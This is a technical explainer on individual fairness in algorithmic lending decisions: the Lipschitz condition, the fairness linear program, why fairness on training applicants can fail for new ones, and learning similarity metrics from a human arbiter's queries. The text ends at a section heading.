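# Extending individual fairness from training data to new applicants

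## What an individual fairness guarantee promises, and to whom

Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision receive similar treatment. The idea comes from research on algorithmic fairness, the part of computer science that deals with discrimination by automated systems in lending, hiring, university admission and advertising. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave it the mathematical form that is now standard. Later authors usually cite the paper as 2012, the year it appeared at a conference.

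Statistical parity, the simplest version of group fairness, requires a lender to approve members of a protected group at the same rate as everyone else. An employer could meet the same requirement for interviews by deliberately choosing the weakest minority candidates and passing over the strong ones. Individual fairness can detect this because it compares individuals rather than group averages.

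The original method computes fair decisions for a fixed list of people. Lenders and employers mostly want a rule for new applicants, and extending the guarantee to those applicants takes further assumptions and work.

### Decisions as probabilities

An ordinary decision rule for a lender maps each loan applicant to one of two outcomes, approval or rejection. Dwork and colleagues use a randomised rule, which maps each applicant x to a probability distribution over outcomes, and the lender draws the outcome from that distribution. With only two outcomes, the probability of approval, p(x), describes the whole distribution.

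Why bring chance into it at all? The trouble is with cut-offs. On the FICO credit score, which runs from 300 to 850, American lenders commonly use 620 as the cut-off for prime-rate loans, according to de Raaij (2026), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard lecture notes. An applicant with 619 then has approval probability 0 and one with 620 has probability 1, though hardly anyone would call them different borrowers. Moving the cut-off only moves the problem to another pair. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove a version of this for applicants who can pay to raise their scores. Suppose a regulator lets the difference in treatment be as large as some constant times the distance between two people. Under a fixed cut-off, some pair breaks the limit, however large the constant. (The proof assumes that the score changes at least in proportion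 to the applicant's features.)

Their remedy is to draw the cut-off at random from a distribution that is spread out enough. If the lender drew it uniformly between 600 and 640, each extra point of credit score in that range would add 1/40 to the approval probability, and the two applicants would have chances of 0.475 and 0.5.

Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) point out in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that under a randomised rule the same person may get a different answer on a second try, which is hard to reconcile with fairness. If each decision is a separate coin flip, two identical applicants with p = 0.5 also get different answers half of the time. Wu and colleagues look for ways to turn a randomised rule into a deterministic one. Their simplest method is to draw a single random number r between 0 and 1 and approve everyone whose approval probability p(x) is at least r. Two applicants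 then get different answers with probability exactly |p(x) − p(y)|, and identical applicants always get the same one. The guarantee applies only to applicants' chances before the draw, because afterwards there is again a fixed cutoff and someone may fall just below it.

### Distance between people, distance between treatments

The similarity metric is a function d(x, y) that expresses how similar two people are, for the decision at hand, as a distance between them. A distance of 0 means that the decision should not distinguish between them. The distance is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is 0 between a person and themselves. Mathematicians also expect a metric to satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from x to z is never more than the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. Dwork and colleagues note that their basic definition works without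 this last property.

The metric is specific to a task, so two people may be close as borrowers and far apart as candidates for a nursing post. It also leaves the business decision open, so two advertisers can use the same metric of creditworthiness even if one wants to reach people with poor credit and the other people with good credit.

It is harder to settle who decides the distances. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator would impose the metric or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and that it would be public and open to debate. They acknowledged that justifying the availability of such a metric was among the most challenging parts of their framework. Similar metrics do exist. In their lecture slides *Approaches to Fair Classification*, Pitassi and Zemel (2019), two of Dwork's co-authors, listed financial and insurance risk metrics as already widely used, "though secret".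 But a credit score ranks people by quality, which is narrower than measuring how alike two people are when several attributes matter. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, still describe individual fairness as usable only after someone has specified a meaningful way to compare people.

Treatments need a distance too. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

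D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|, summing over every outcome a.

De Raaij's notes give an example of two users with three possible outcomes. The first user has probabilities 0.10, 0.21 and 0.69, and the second has 0.11, 0.20 and 0.69. The absolute differences are 0.01, 0.01 and 0, so the total variation distance, which is half their sum, is 0.01. For yes/no decisions, the distance between two applicants with approval probabilities p and q is |p − q|, because their approval and rejection probabilities each differ by that amount.

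Individual fairness in its formal version, the Lipschitz condition, ties the two distances together. For every pair of people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where M(x) is the distribution over outcomes that the rule assigns to x. For the lender this reads |p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y). At distance 0 the approval probabilities must be equal. At distance 0.1 they may differ by up to ten percentage points, and at distance 1 or more there is no constraint at all. The scale of the metric therefore matters as much as the ordering, and whoever sets it has to put very similar people near 0 and very dissimilar ones near 1.

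The Lipschitz condition only limits how much two people's approval probabilities can differ, given the distance between them. A lender that approves everyone with probability 0.3 satisfies it, since all the differences are zero. A lender that gives the better of two borrowers the lower chance can also satisfy it, as long as the gap is small enough. The condition does, however, give a single person a way to complain. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that any notion of individual fairness should rest on comparisons, and that every failure should leave finite evidence. The Lipschitz condition meets both demands, because a person can show a violation by naming one other person, the two approval probabilities and the distance.

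### The fairness linear program

A constant rule is always fair, so fairness alone cannot pick out a useful rule. Dwork and colleagues add a loss function L(x, a), the lender's loss from giving outcome a to person x, and look for the rule that minimises this loss while obeying the Lipschitz condition. They show that this is a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear in the unknowns and which can be solved efficiently.

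For yes/no decisions about n listed people, the program has these parts:

- The unknowns are the n approval probabilities p(x), each between 0 and 1.
- The objective is the average expected loss. Each person x contributes p(x) · L(x, approve) + (1 − p(x)) · L(x, reject), and the program minimises the average over the list.
- Each pair of people x and y contributes one fairness constraint, |p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

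The constraint |p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y) isn't linear, but it is equivalent to two linear inequalities, p(x) − p(y) ≤ d(x, y) and p(y) − p(x) ≤ d(x, y). With more than two outcomes, the unknowns are whole distributions, and a few auxiliary variables per pair make the constraints linear. The problem stays manageable for lists of moderate length. With two outcomes, a thousand applicants give 1,000 unknowns and 499,500 pairs, so 999,000 inequalities.

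Dwork and colleagues deliberately divided the work between two parties because they did not trust the vendor, their term for the company making the decisions. The vendor can put whatever it likes into the loss function, including its market research and its prejudices, but a trusted party that holds the data classifies people under constraints the vendor cannot relax.

### Ann and Ben

Suppose the list has two people, Ann and Ben, and the lender prefers to approve Ann and reject Ben. Its loss is 1 for rejecting Ann, 1 for approving Ben, and 0 for each preferred decision. The distance between Ann and Ben is 0.5.

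Write a for Ann's approval probability and b for Ben's. The lender makes its first kind of error with probability 1 − a and its second with probability b, so the total expected loss is

(1 − a) + b = 1 − (a − b).

The program minimises the average loss, which is half this total and has the same solutions. The total depends only on the gap a − b, which the lender wants as wide as possible. The fairness constraint caps the gap at 0.5, so the lender achieves its lowest total loss, 0.5, exactly when a − b = 0.5. Without the constraint, the lowest loss would be zero, so fairness adds half an error in expectation for this lender.

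Every optimum has the two probabilities 0.5 apart, but there are infinitely many of them. Ann can have 1 and Ben 0.5. Ann can have 0.5 and Ben 0. To Ben these are very different offers, an even chance of a loan or no chance whatever, and yet both are fair in the formal sense and both cost the lender the same. The constraint protects Ben's standing relative to Ann and leaves the level to the loss function. If approving Ben cost 2 instead of 1, the tie would disappear and the only optimum would be 0.5 for Ann and 0 for Ben. With equal costs somebody has to choose, and the choice here is 0.9 for Ann and 0.4 for Ben:

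| Person | Approval probability |
|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 |
| Ben | 0.4 |

How the lender draws the outcomes still matters. If it uses one random number for both applicants, it approves both 40% of the time, only Ann 50% of the time and neither 10% of the time. If it draws a separate number for each, there is a 4% chance (0.1 × 0.4) that Ben gets the loan and Ann doesn't.

### The people who are not on the list

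The solution to the linear program is that table. It has one row for each listed person and no formula that the lender could apply to someone else's income and repayment history. A third applicant who arrives the next morning has no row. The lender could add her to the list and solve the program again if it knew her distances to Ann and Ben, but the new solution might change the probabilities for Ann and Ben, who may already have received their decisions.

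Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this in Remark 2.1, after setting out the program. They take the list to be the set of all real individuals rather than all possible descriptions of an individual, which could be an enormous set. They add that one may have access only to a subsample of the people of interest, which brings "the additional challenge of extrapolating a classifier over the entire set". They don't say there how to do this, although later in the paper, for a different purpose, they extend a rule from some people to others by copying the decision of the nearest neighbour.

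Listing every possible description in advance is impractical. As de Raaij notes, m yes/no features allow 2^m different individuals. Thirty features allow more than a billion, and the program would need a constraint for each of more than 10^17 pairs.

The gap is a little surprising given the paper's motivating example. Dwork and colleagues start from a 2010 *Wall Street Journal* article about a tracking network that sorted visitors to a credit card company's website into 66 market segments. The company used these segments to decide which cards to show first-time visitors, whom nobody could have listed beforehand.

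In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), three of whom had co-written the preprint two years earlier, name two obstacles in its framework. First, it assumes the metric is given. They write that this may be unrealistic and that, to some extent, it only turns the problem of fair classification into the problem of finding a fair distance function. Second, the framework does not treat fairness as a learning problem, so it works out decisions for the people it starts with but offers no way to extend them to anyone else. Their solution was to learn a recoding of personal data that applies to anyone.

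The two obstacles compound each other for a new applicant. Suppose an expert panel had supplied the distance between Ann and Ben by hand. The panel has never looked at the third applicant, so her constraints have no distances on the right-hand side. Even if the lender had a way to make a decision about her, nobody could check whether it was fair.

### A list, a sample and a population

A list is enough for a university that collects every application by a deadline and decides on them together. It knows exactly whom it is deciding about, and if it has the distances, it can run the linear program on this year's applicants. A lender that answers applications as they come in has files on past applicants, but it needs a rule, a function that takes any applicant's data and returns an approval probability.

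In statistical terms, the applicants a lender has on file are a finite sample, and everyone who might apply is the population. Formally, the population is a probability distribution over people, with each person weighted by how likely they are to apply. Learning about the population from the sample requires an assumption about how the sample was drawn, and the standard assumption is independent draws from the same distribution. "Independent" means that one person's presence in the sample does not change the chance that any other person appears in it. "The same distribution" means that the population did not change while the lender collected its files, and claims about future applicants also require that it not change afterward. Real lending can violate both conditions. A customer who persuades three cousins to apply breaks independence, and a lender that collected its files in one city and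 then opens in another faces a different population.

A property generalises when it carries over from the sample to the population. Whether accuracy generalises is a routine question in machine learning, and Rothblum and Yona (2018) ask the same question about fairness in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*. They credit the 2012 work with solving the optimisation problem for a given collection of individuals. Their own goal is to take a metric and a sample of independent draws and produce a rule that is fair for the population from which the sample was drawn.

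This changes which pairs the phrase "for every pair" covers in the Lipschitz condition. In the linear program, it covers pairs on the list, such as Ann and Ben. For a rule that anyone may face, it would also have to cover a past applicant paired with a new one, and two new applicants whom the lender had not seen when it made the rule. Even a fairness score for one person depends on the people she is compared with. Zhao and Ng score each individual by comparing her prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for people similar to her, and they warn that changing the reference population can change her score even if her prediction stays the same. To score a single new person, they suggest keeping the reference population fixed and connecting her to it with the same similarity function.

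According to Rothblum and Yona, a rule that satisfies the individual fairness condition on every pair in a large sample generally cannot be trusted to satisfy it on every pair in the population.

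## Why fairness among training applicants can fail for new ones

A lender can treat every training applicant fairly and still fail a new applicant in four ways. Its method may produce no decision for her. It may produce a decision that can't be checked for fairness, because nobody knows how similar she is to other applicants. Its rule may cover everyone but be unfair only to applicants unlike any in the training data. Or the people who apply may have changed since the lender collected its training data. Each failure needs a different repair, and more data helps with only some of them.

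### No decision for the new applicant

The fairness linear program has no row for a new applicant, so it doesn't produce what *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) calls an inductive rule, one that carries over from examples to unseen cases.

Researchers sometimes accept this gap deliberately. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, describe a way to correct an existing model's predictions for N people when someone doubts that the predictions are fair. The procedure looks for fairer predictions that stay as close as possible to the old ones. It represents each person by a string of N numbers, with a 1 in that person's position and zeros elsewhere. The strings don't include income or repayment history. This representation gives each person a separate number that the procedure can adjust, but person N + 1 has no position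 in the string. Kim and colleagues accept that the guarantee covers only the N individuals. In exchange, the predictions don't have to follow a formula, so they can be at least as accurate as predictions that do.

A lender that decides on applicants as they arrive cannot rely on a table of decisions that covers only the training applicants. It can either train a function of applicants' data from the start or extend the finished table to new applicants, which requires their distances to the people in the table.

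### No distance to the new applicant

Suppose the lender has a formula that gives everyone an approval probability. Whether the formula is fair to a new applicant depends on the similarity metric, and the lender may know the metric only for pairs that an expert panel has judged.

The lender may not be able to work out the missing distances from the new applicant's file. Kim and colleagues point out that the people who design the metric may use information that the lender lacks, such as sensitive attributes that it may not hold for legal reasons. For example, a borrower might miss three payments while she is in hospital. The panel knows this and puts her at distance 0 from a borrower who missed none. It puts a third borrower, who missed three payments for no good reason, at distance 0.6 from the one who missed none. If the lender's files record only missed payments, the two pairs look identical,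 and no formula that uses only those files can give both distances.

Ann and Ben, the two applicants from the linear program, are 0.5 apart and have approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Now Clara applies, and the panel has never compared her with anyone. If she is an exact match for Ann, fairness requires giving her 0.9, but if she is an exact match for Ben, it requires 0.4. The lender can be fair in either case only if it gives Ann and Ben the same probability too, and the same argument applies to every other pair on its list. So only the constant rule, which treats everybody alike, guarantees fairness whatever Clara's distances turn out to be. The triangle inequality doesn't rule out an exact match, because a copy of Ann would have exactly Ann's distances to everyone else.

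Kim and colleagues make the general point that no method can use a sample of distances to guarantee fairness for all pairs if the metric can be anything. Their version of the Lipschitz condition allows a small fixed tolerance, but the example would need a tolerance of 0.25 even with Clara's best compromise of 0.65.

Judging every pair in a list of 1,000 people would take the panel about twenty years at a hundred pairs per working day, and the list still wouldn't include new applicants such as Clara. Dwork and colleagues left open how many questions experts would have to answer to reconstruct a whole metric to within a given factor. Comparisons across groups matter most for discrimination, and Dwork and colleagues thought these might need human insight, though they expected machine learning to help with comparisons within a group.

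Assuming that the metric has a particular form repairs this failure, because judgements about some pairs then give information about others. Without such an assumption, the experts have to compare each new applicant with someone when she arrives. The remaining failures occur even when the lender knows the whole metric.

### Fair on every training pair

Suppose credit scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two applicants is the difference between their scores. Two training applicants have scores of 0.2 and 0.9, and the lender gives them approval probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The lender then adopts a rule for everyone that gives applicants with scores below 0.55 an approval probability of 0.2 and all others 0.8.

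| Scores | Distance | Difference in approval probability | Lipschitz condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | holds |
| 0.54 and 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.6 | fails |

The training pair satisfies the fairness condition by a wide margin. But two new applicants at 0.54 and 0.56, who are nearly identical under the metric, have chances that differ by sixty percentage points.

The two training decisions do not cause the unfairness, because a fair rule can produce them too. The straight line through them, p(x) = 0.2 + (6/7)(x − 0.2), gives the training applicants the same probabilities and the new ones 0.49 and 0.51. Its slope is below 1, so it is fair to every pair of scores. A check on the training pair cannot distinguish this line from the rule with the jump, because both give that pair the same probabilities.

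*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) describes the same weakness in general terms. The Lipschitz constant of a rule is the largest ratio, over all pairs of people, of the difference in their treatment to the distance between them. Every model has one on a finite dataset, provided that no two different people are at distance 0, because a finite list of ratios has a largest one. Here the constant is 0.6/0.7, about 0.86, for both rules on the training pair. The line keeps that constant over the whole range of scores. The jump's ratio is 30 between scores of 0.54 and 0.56 and 300 between 0.549 and 0.551, and it grows without limit as the two scores approach 0.55 from opposite sides.

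A larger sample of applicants would quickly reveal this jump, because it breaks the condition for any two people on opposite sides of 0.55 who are less than 0.6 apart. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about one random pair in three would fit that description, so even a sample of a few dozen would almost certainly contain many such pairs. A larger sample helps much less when the unfairness affects kinds of people who are rare among applicants.

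### A group missing from the sample

Rothblum and Yona give the example of a very small part of the population with no members in the training set. A rule can discriminate against these people and still look perfectly fair on the data.

Suppose the group makes up 0.1% of the population and the lender draws 1,000 applicants independently. Each draw misses the group with probability 0.999, so all of them miss it with probability

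0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

Suppose the lender rejects every member of the group and uses the straight-line rule for everyone else. A member with a score of 0.9 has no chance of a loan, while a non-member with the same score has a chance of 0.8. In more than a third of possible samples, an audit of all 499,500 pairs would find no violation. Rothblum and Yona call this a "false facade" of fairness.

The sample has roughly another 37% chance of containing exactly one member of the group. The audit would then catch the rejections, because the sample would also contain similar people who were accepted. But it could not detect a rule that treats members of the group differently from each other, since that takes at least two of them, and a sample of 1,000 has two or more only about 26% of the time.

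A sample of about 3,000 applicants would include at least one member of a group that makes up one in 1,000 with 95% probability. But a group that makes up one in 3,000 would still have a 37% chance of being absent. For any sample size n, a group with a share of 1/n is absent about 37% of the time, so no finite sample can guarantee that no group, however small, is mistreated.

Yurochkin and Sun (2021) describe the extreme case in *SENSEI*, where they note that it is generally impossible to detect violations on a set of measure zero, which is a set of people whose total probability is zero. If scores can take any value between 0 and 1, the people with a score of exactly 0.55 form such a set, and a rule could reject them all without any sample revealing it. This seems to matter little in practice, since with probability one no such person ever applies. The group of 0.1% matters more, because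 a lender with a million applicants a year would meet about a thousand of its members.

The lender can address this failure by protecting only groups above a stated size and drawing a sample large enough to represent them. It can instead restrict the rule to a form too simple to single out a few people, such as a straight line in the credit score. Kim and colleagues suggest that a regulator who picks the pairs for the experts can also make sure that the groups it wants to protect are well represented, but someone has to identify those groups beforehand.

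Research on group fairness has found similar conditions. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) bounds the gap between fairness in the training data and fairness in the population. The bound uses mutual information, which here measures how much the trained model and subsets of its training data reveal about each other. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives two conditions for the difference between two groups' average scores to carry over from sample to population: the rule must not adapt too closely to the sample, and neither group's share of the population may shrink towards zero. Keeping information about group membership out of the rule is not enough, because the rule can still overfit the applicants' other features. Both papers deal with group averages, which are easier to guarantee than a constraint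 on every pair of applicants.

### The applicants change

The Lipschitz condition applies to two people and the distance between them, regardless of how common either person is. A rule that satisfies it for every possible pair will therefore still satisfy it for new applicants. The straight-line rule based on credit score is one example.

A lender that has only checked a sample is not protected if the applicant population changes. Suppose its rule is unfair only in pairs of applicants that include a member of one group. In the city where the lender collected its files, the group makes up 0.1% of applicants, so about 0.2% of random pairs include a member. If the lender then opens in a city where the group makes up 20% of applicants, 36% of pairs include one. An error rate that looked harmless in the first city may be serious in the second, even though the rule and the metric are the same.

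Group fairness depends on the population by definition. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) gives the example of statistical parity in university admissions, which depends on who applies to a programme in a given term. No recoding of applicants' data designed in advance can guarantee parity for later terms. According to the paper, so many others report success because most of them, if not all, assume that the designer has access to the distribution of the people the system will be used to judge, and this assumption is justified only in very limited situations.

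A fresh sample from the new population fixes this failure, and so does a justified assumption about how far the population could have shifted. Both come up again when a rule is used over time.

### Hidden counterparts

Suppose now that the lender has a formula for everyone, knows the full metric and faces a population that never changes. It might reasonably insist on perfect fairness, with no unfair pair in the population. Rothblum and Yona prove that this demand can make a trivial learning task impossible for any efficient algorithm. An efficient algorithm here is one that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

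In the simplified version of the construction, each applicant has n yes/no features, and all 2^n combinations are equally likely. The first feature determines whether the applicant will repay. The lender wants to approve exactly those who will, so the ideal rule uses only the first feature and does not need to be learned. A rule's error is the average gap between its approval probability and the right answer, which is 1 for applicants who will repay and 0 for those who won't.

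The lender receives one of two metrics:

- Under the unconstrained metric, any two different people are at distance 1. Fairness then rules nothing out, and the first-feature rule is perfectly fair with an error of 0.
- Under the paired metric, everyone who will repay has a hidden counterpart who won't, and the distance between the two is 0. All other pairs are at distance 1.

Under the paired metric, a perfectly fair rule must give both counterparts the same approval probability p. Its error is 1 − p on the one who will repay and p on the other, which averages to 1/2. The whole population consists of such pairs, so every perfectly fair rule has an error of 1/2.

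The construction would fail if the lender could see which metric it had. To prevent that, it uses a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string of bits into a longer one that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from a truly random string. The metric comes with a public string y of 2n bits, and anyone can compute the distance between two different applicants as follows:

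1. Compare their first features. If these agree, the distance is 1.
2. If they differ, go through the other n − 1 features and write 1 where the applicants differ and 0 where they agree.
3. Feed the result to the generator. If the output equals y, the distance is 0. Otherwise it is 1.

For the paired metric, the designer picks a secret string s of n − 1 bits and publishes y, the generator's output on s. Each applicant's counterpart is the person who differs from her only in the first feature and in those remaining features that s marks with a 1. With four features and s = 101, for example, the counterpart of (yes, yes, no, no) is (no, no, no, yes).

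For the unconstrained metric, the designer draws y truly at random. The generator can output at most 2^(n−1) of the 2^(2n) bit strings of length 2n, so the chance that y is one of its outputs is at most 1 in 2^(n+1). If y is not an output, no two applicants are at distance 0.

Telling the two metrics apart therefore means distinguishing the generator's output from random bits. Training data doesn't help either. With 100 features and a million applicants, the sample has about 5 × 10^11 pairs, and the chance that at least one of them is a pair of counterparts is about 4 in 10^19. So the first-feature rule will pass every check on the training pairs under both metrics.

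If an efficient learning algorithm often finds a rule with an error clearly below 1/2 under the unconstrained metric, it must do so almost as often under the paired metric. Otherwise anyone could tell random strings from pseudorandom ones by running the algorithm and measuring the error of its rule. But under the paired metric, every rule with an error below 1/2 is unfair to someone. So an efficient algorithm that practically never outputs an unfair rule must produce errors near 1/2 under both metrics, which is no better than giving everyone a 50% chance. This holds even when the metric constrains nothing and a perfectly fair, perfectly accurate rule exists, because the algorithm can easily find that rule but cannot verify that it is fair.

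The difficulty arises even without borderline applicants. In the full theorem, applicants lie in a continuous space, and those who will repay are well separated from those who won't.

### How much the result assumes

The proof requires pseudorandom generators, which cryptographers can build from any one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Rothblum and Yona therefore assume only that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. According to Quanta Magazine's *computational complexity* (2022), no function in current use has been proved to be one-way, and secure cryptography is impossible if no one-way functions exist. If P equalled NP, meaning roughly that every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve, the assumption would be false and perfectly fair learning would be tractable.

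Events in 2026 have tested related assumptions. In October, OpenAI published a proof, with a formal version that a computer can check, against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow algorithms for certain logic problems must be. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that refuting the hypothesis would not establish that P equals NP. Parekh (2026), in *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades after AI companies privately disclosed weaknesses in encryption systems now in use. The same report cites government agencies as seeing no immediate and widespread threat to cryptography. Breaking one system wouldn't disprove the theorem's assumption, which is only that some one-way function exists.

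The choice of metric is a more serious limitation. Rothblum and Yona concede that their metrics are "arguably contrived", although they obey the triangle inequality. A regulator is unlikely to declare two borrowers identical because a cryptographic function of their differences matches a published string. The theorem rules out an efficient, perfectly fair learning method that works for every metric, but the task may be easy for a particular one. When distance is the difference between two credit scores, for example, checking the slope of the straight line is enough to prove it fair to everyone. Rothblum and Yona leave open which natural classes of metrics escape the hardness result.

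### Too little information or too little time

Clara's missing distances and the group absent from the sample are statistical limits, because the lender lacks information that a faster computer cannot supply. The lender's data are consistent with two different worlds, and a rule that is fair in one is unfair in the other. The lender can rule one out only with more data or an assumption.

With the hidden counterparts, the lender has all the information it needs, because the string y determines every distance. It could run the generator on each possible secret and check whether any of them produces y. But with 100 features there are 2^99 secrets, and at a billion per second the search would take about 20 trillion years. Rothblum and Yona describe a similarly slow method that works for any metric. It lists all possible rules, discards each one that is unfair to any pair in the population, and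 keeps the most accurate of the rest. A simpler metric might lift this limit, but more applicants would not, because the limit is computational.

Kim and colleagues find both limits even when they require fairness only on average over large sets of pairs. They prove that the predictions are nearly useless unless the number of sampled distances grows with the logarithm of the number of sets. They also show that if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm finds near-optimal predictions for every metric and every collection of sets.

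Rothblum and Yona avoid the problem of hidden counterparts by tolerating a small share of unfair pairs, which makes an efficient algorithm possible for the same task. Under the paired metric, the first-feature rule treats only one in 2^n random pairs unfairly, so it easily meets the relaxed condition. But every applicant it rejects has an exact match in the population whom it approves.

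## Learning a similarity metric that covers people nobody has compared

An expert panel can judge only the applicants it sees. If the panel has never compared Clara with anyone, a lender that wants to be fair to her has to predict how the panel would have compared her with other applicants. Dwork and colleagues left open how many pairs the experts would have to judge before anyone could compute the distance between every two applicants to within a factor of C. With C = 2, a true distance of 0.4 could be estimated as anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

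They noticed a resemblance to spanners, which are compact descriptions of a metric that approximately preserve every distance. They also suggested an easier version of the problem, in which the distances for a certain fraction of pairs may be arbitrarily wrong. Most later researchers accept that some pairs will be wrong, and some of them no longer treat overestimating and underestimating a distance as equally bad.

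### Overstated and understated distances

Underestimating the distance between two people can make a lender's decisions less accurate, but overestimating it can make them unfair. Ann and Ben are 0.5 apart under the true metric, and the lender wants the gap between their approval probabilities to be as wide as possible. If it believes the distance is 0.3, it sets the probabilities 0.3 apart. The decisions are still fair, but its total expected loss is 0.7 instead of 0.5. If it believes the distance is 0.8, it sets the probabilities 0.8 apart, which reduces its loss to 0.2 but exceeds the true limit by 0.3.

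Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, therefore aims for a submetric, an estimate that overstates no distance by more than a small α. Subtracting α from every estimate, and replacing negative results with 0, removes any overstatement. An estimate of 0 for every pair would also qualify, but the lender could then use only the constant rule. So Ilvento also tracks how many random pairs keep at least a given fraction of their true distance, such as half.

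Understating distances can still do some harm. A submetric may reverse an ordering, placing Ann closer to Clara than to Ben when every judge thinks the opposite. Ilvento compares this to a tax system that treats the richest and the poorest alike and the middle class differently. The Lipschitz condition doesn't forbid such a system, but many people would call it unfair.

Where the overstatements fall also matters. If the metric slightly overstates many of the distances between a large group and everyone else, a lender that wants to discriminate against the group can treat all of its members slightly worse. A few large errors scattered across the population are harder to exploit.

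### One reference person

Ilvento's judge is a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field and can recognise similar applicants without having to describe the metric. The arbiter answers two main types of question. A triplet query asks whether person a is closer to b or to c. A numerical query asks how far apart two people are on a scale from 0 to 1. Ilvento treats numerical queries as harder to answer than triplet queries, because few people are used to giving such numbers consistently and staying consistent gets harder as the number of answers grows.

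The main results assume that there is one arbiter, or several who always agree, that the arbiter's opinions don't change, and that the triplet answers match the numerical ones.

Suppose the arbiter compares everyone with one past applicant, Ruth, whom Ilvento would call a representative. For any representative r and any two people x and y, the triangle inequality gives D(r, x) ≤ D(r, y) + D(x, y). Rearranging this, and then swapping x and y, gives

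|D(r, x) − D(r, y)| ≤ D(x, y).

The difference between two people's distances from Ruth is therefore never more than the distance between them. Say that Ann is 0.2 from Ruth, Ben 0.6 and Clara 0.7. The triangle inequality also gives an upper limit, the sum of the two distances, which stops at 1 because the scale does:

| Pair | Lowest possible distance | Highest possible distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 0.4 | 0.8 |
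| Ann and Clara | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Ben and Clara | 0.1 | 1 |

The lender uses the lowest possible distances because they cannot overstate how different two applicants are. Ann's approval probability is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.4, so Clara's must be within 0.5 of Ann's and within 0.1 of Ben's. Any probability from 0.4 to 0.5 is certain to treat her fairly relative to both. The lender needed only one numerical answer about Clara to find this range. Without any judgement about her, it could be sure of fairness only by treating everyone alike.

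The bound can also be useless. If two applicants are both 0.3 from Ruth, the difference between their distances from her is 0, but the applicants could be identical or as much as 0.6 apart.

### Sorting first, measuring second

A lender with N past applicants could ask for each one's distance from Ruth, which takes N numerical queries. Ilvento replaces most of them with triplet queries in a procedure that works as follows:

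1. Sort everyone by distance from Ruth. The arbiter only has to say which of two applicants is closer to her, so a standard sorting method works, and it needs on the order of N log N triplet queries.
2. Ask for the numerical distances of the first and last people in the sorted list.
3. If the two distances differ by more than α, split the list in half and repeat step 2 on each half.
4. Otherwise, give everyone in that stretch the distance of its first member.

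For a fixed α, the number of numerical queries grows no faster than the logarithm of N. Inserting 1,000 applicants into the sorted list one at a time takes at most about 9,000 triplet queries in total. If α is 0.1 and the distances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, four rounds of splitting produce 16 stretches, and the arbiter supplies only about 17 numbers. At a hundred queries a day, the triplets would take about 90 working days, compared with twenty years for judging every pair.

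The rounding in step 4 can slightly overstate differences. Suppose one applicant is 0.39 from Ruth and gets the label 0.30, while another is 0.40 from her and gets the label 0.40. The true difference is 0.01, but the estimated difference is 0.10. Because rounding lowers each distance by at most α, it cannot inflate a difference by more than α, so the result is still an α-submetric.

Real arbiters cannot tell a distance of 0.39 from one of 0.40, so a relaxed version of the model lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide and give numerical answers that are off by a bounded amount. The number of numerical queries then no longer depends on N, because the arbiter puts indistinguishable people in the same bin. However, the estimate's error is larger, up to four times the bound on the arbiter's error. If the arbiter's numbers can be off by 0.05, the estimate can overstate a distance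 by 0.2.

### How many representatives

Each representative gives a lower bound on the distance between every pair of people. The largest of several lower bounds is still a lower bound, so the lender can add representatives and take the maximum for each pair. Ilvento shows that a representative at distance s from either member of a pair gives a bound at most 2s below the pair's true distance. If a representative is 0.05 from Clara, the lender knows all her distances to within 0.1.

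The lender can draw the representatives at random and hope to land near most people. Suppose that a share a of the population lives in dense neighbourhoods, meaning that each of these people has at least a share b of the population within distance γ. Ilvento proves that a random set of

(1/b) · ln(1/(bδ))

representatives comes within 3γ of all of them, with probability at least 1 − δ. With b = 0.04 and δ = 0.05, this is 25 · ln 500, or 156 people after rounding up. The size of the population doesn't enter the formula.

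At most 25 non-overlapping neighbourhoods can each hold 4% of the population. A random draw misses a given one with probability 0.96, so 156 draws all miss it with probability 0.0017, and the chance that they miss at least one of the 25 is at most about 4%. Anyone whose neighbourhood overlaps one that contains a representative is at most 3γ from that representative, which explains the factor of 3.

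Each person may be up to 3γ from their representative, so the distance between two people can shrink by up to 6γ. In one of Ilvento's illustrations, people are points in a square, and 31% of them have at least 4% of the population within 0.1. With γ = 0.1, the loss can reach 0.6, so only pairs at least 1.2 apart would be sure to keep half their distance. The maximum distance is 1, so the 156 representatives provide no useful guarantee. If the neighbours were within 0.02 instead, the guarantee would cover pairs at least 0.24 apart. Ilvento describes the bounds as conservative and suggests measuring on a sample how much of the distance is preserved.

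### Placing people the arbiter never sees

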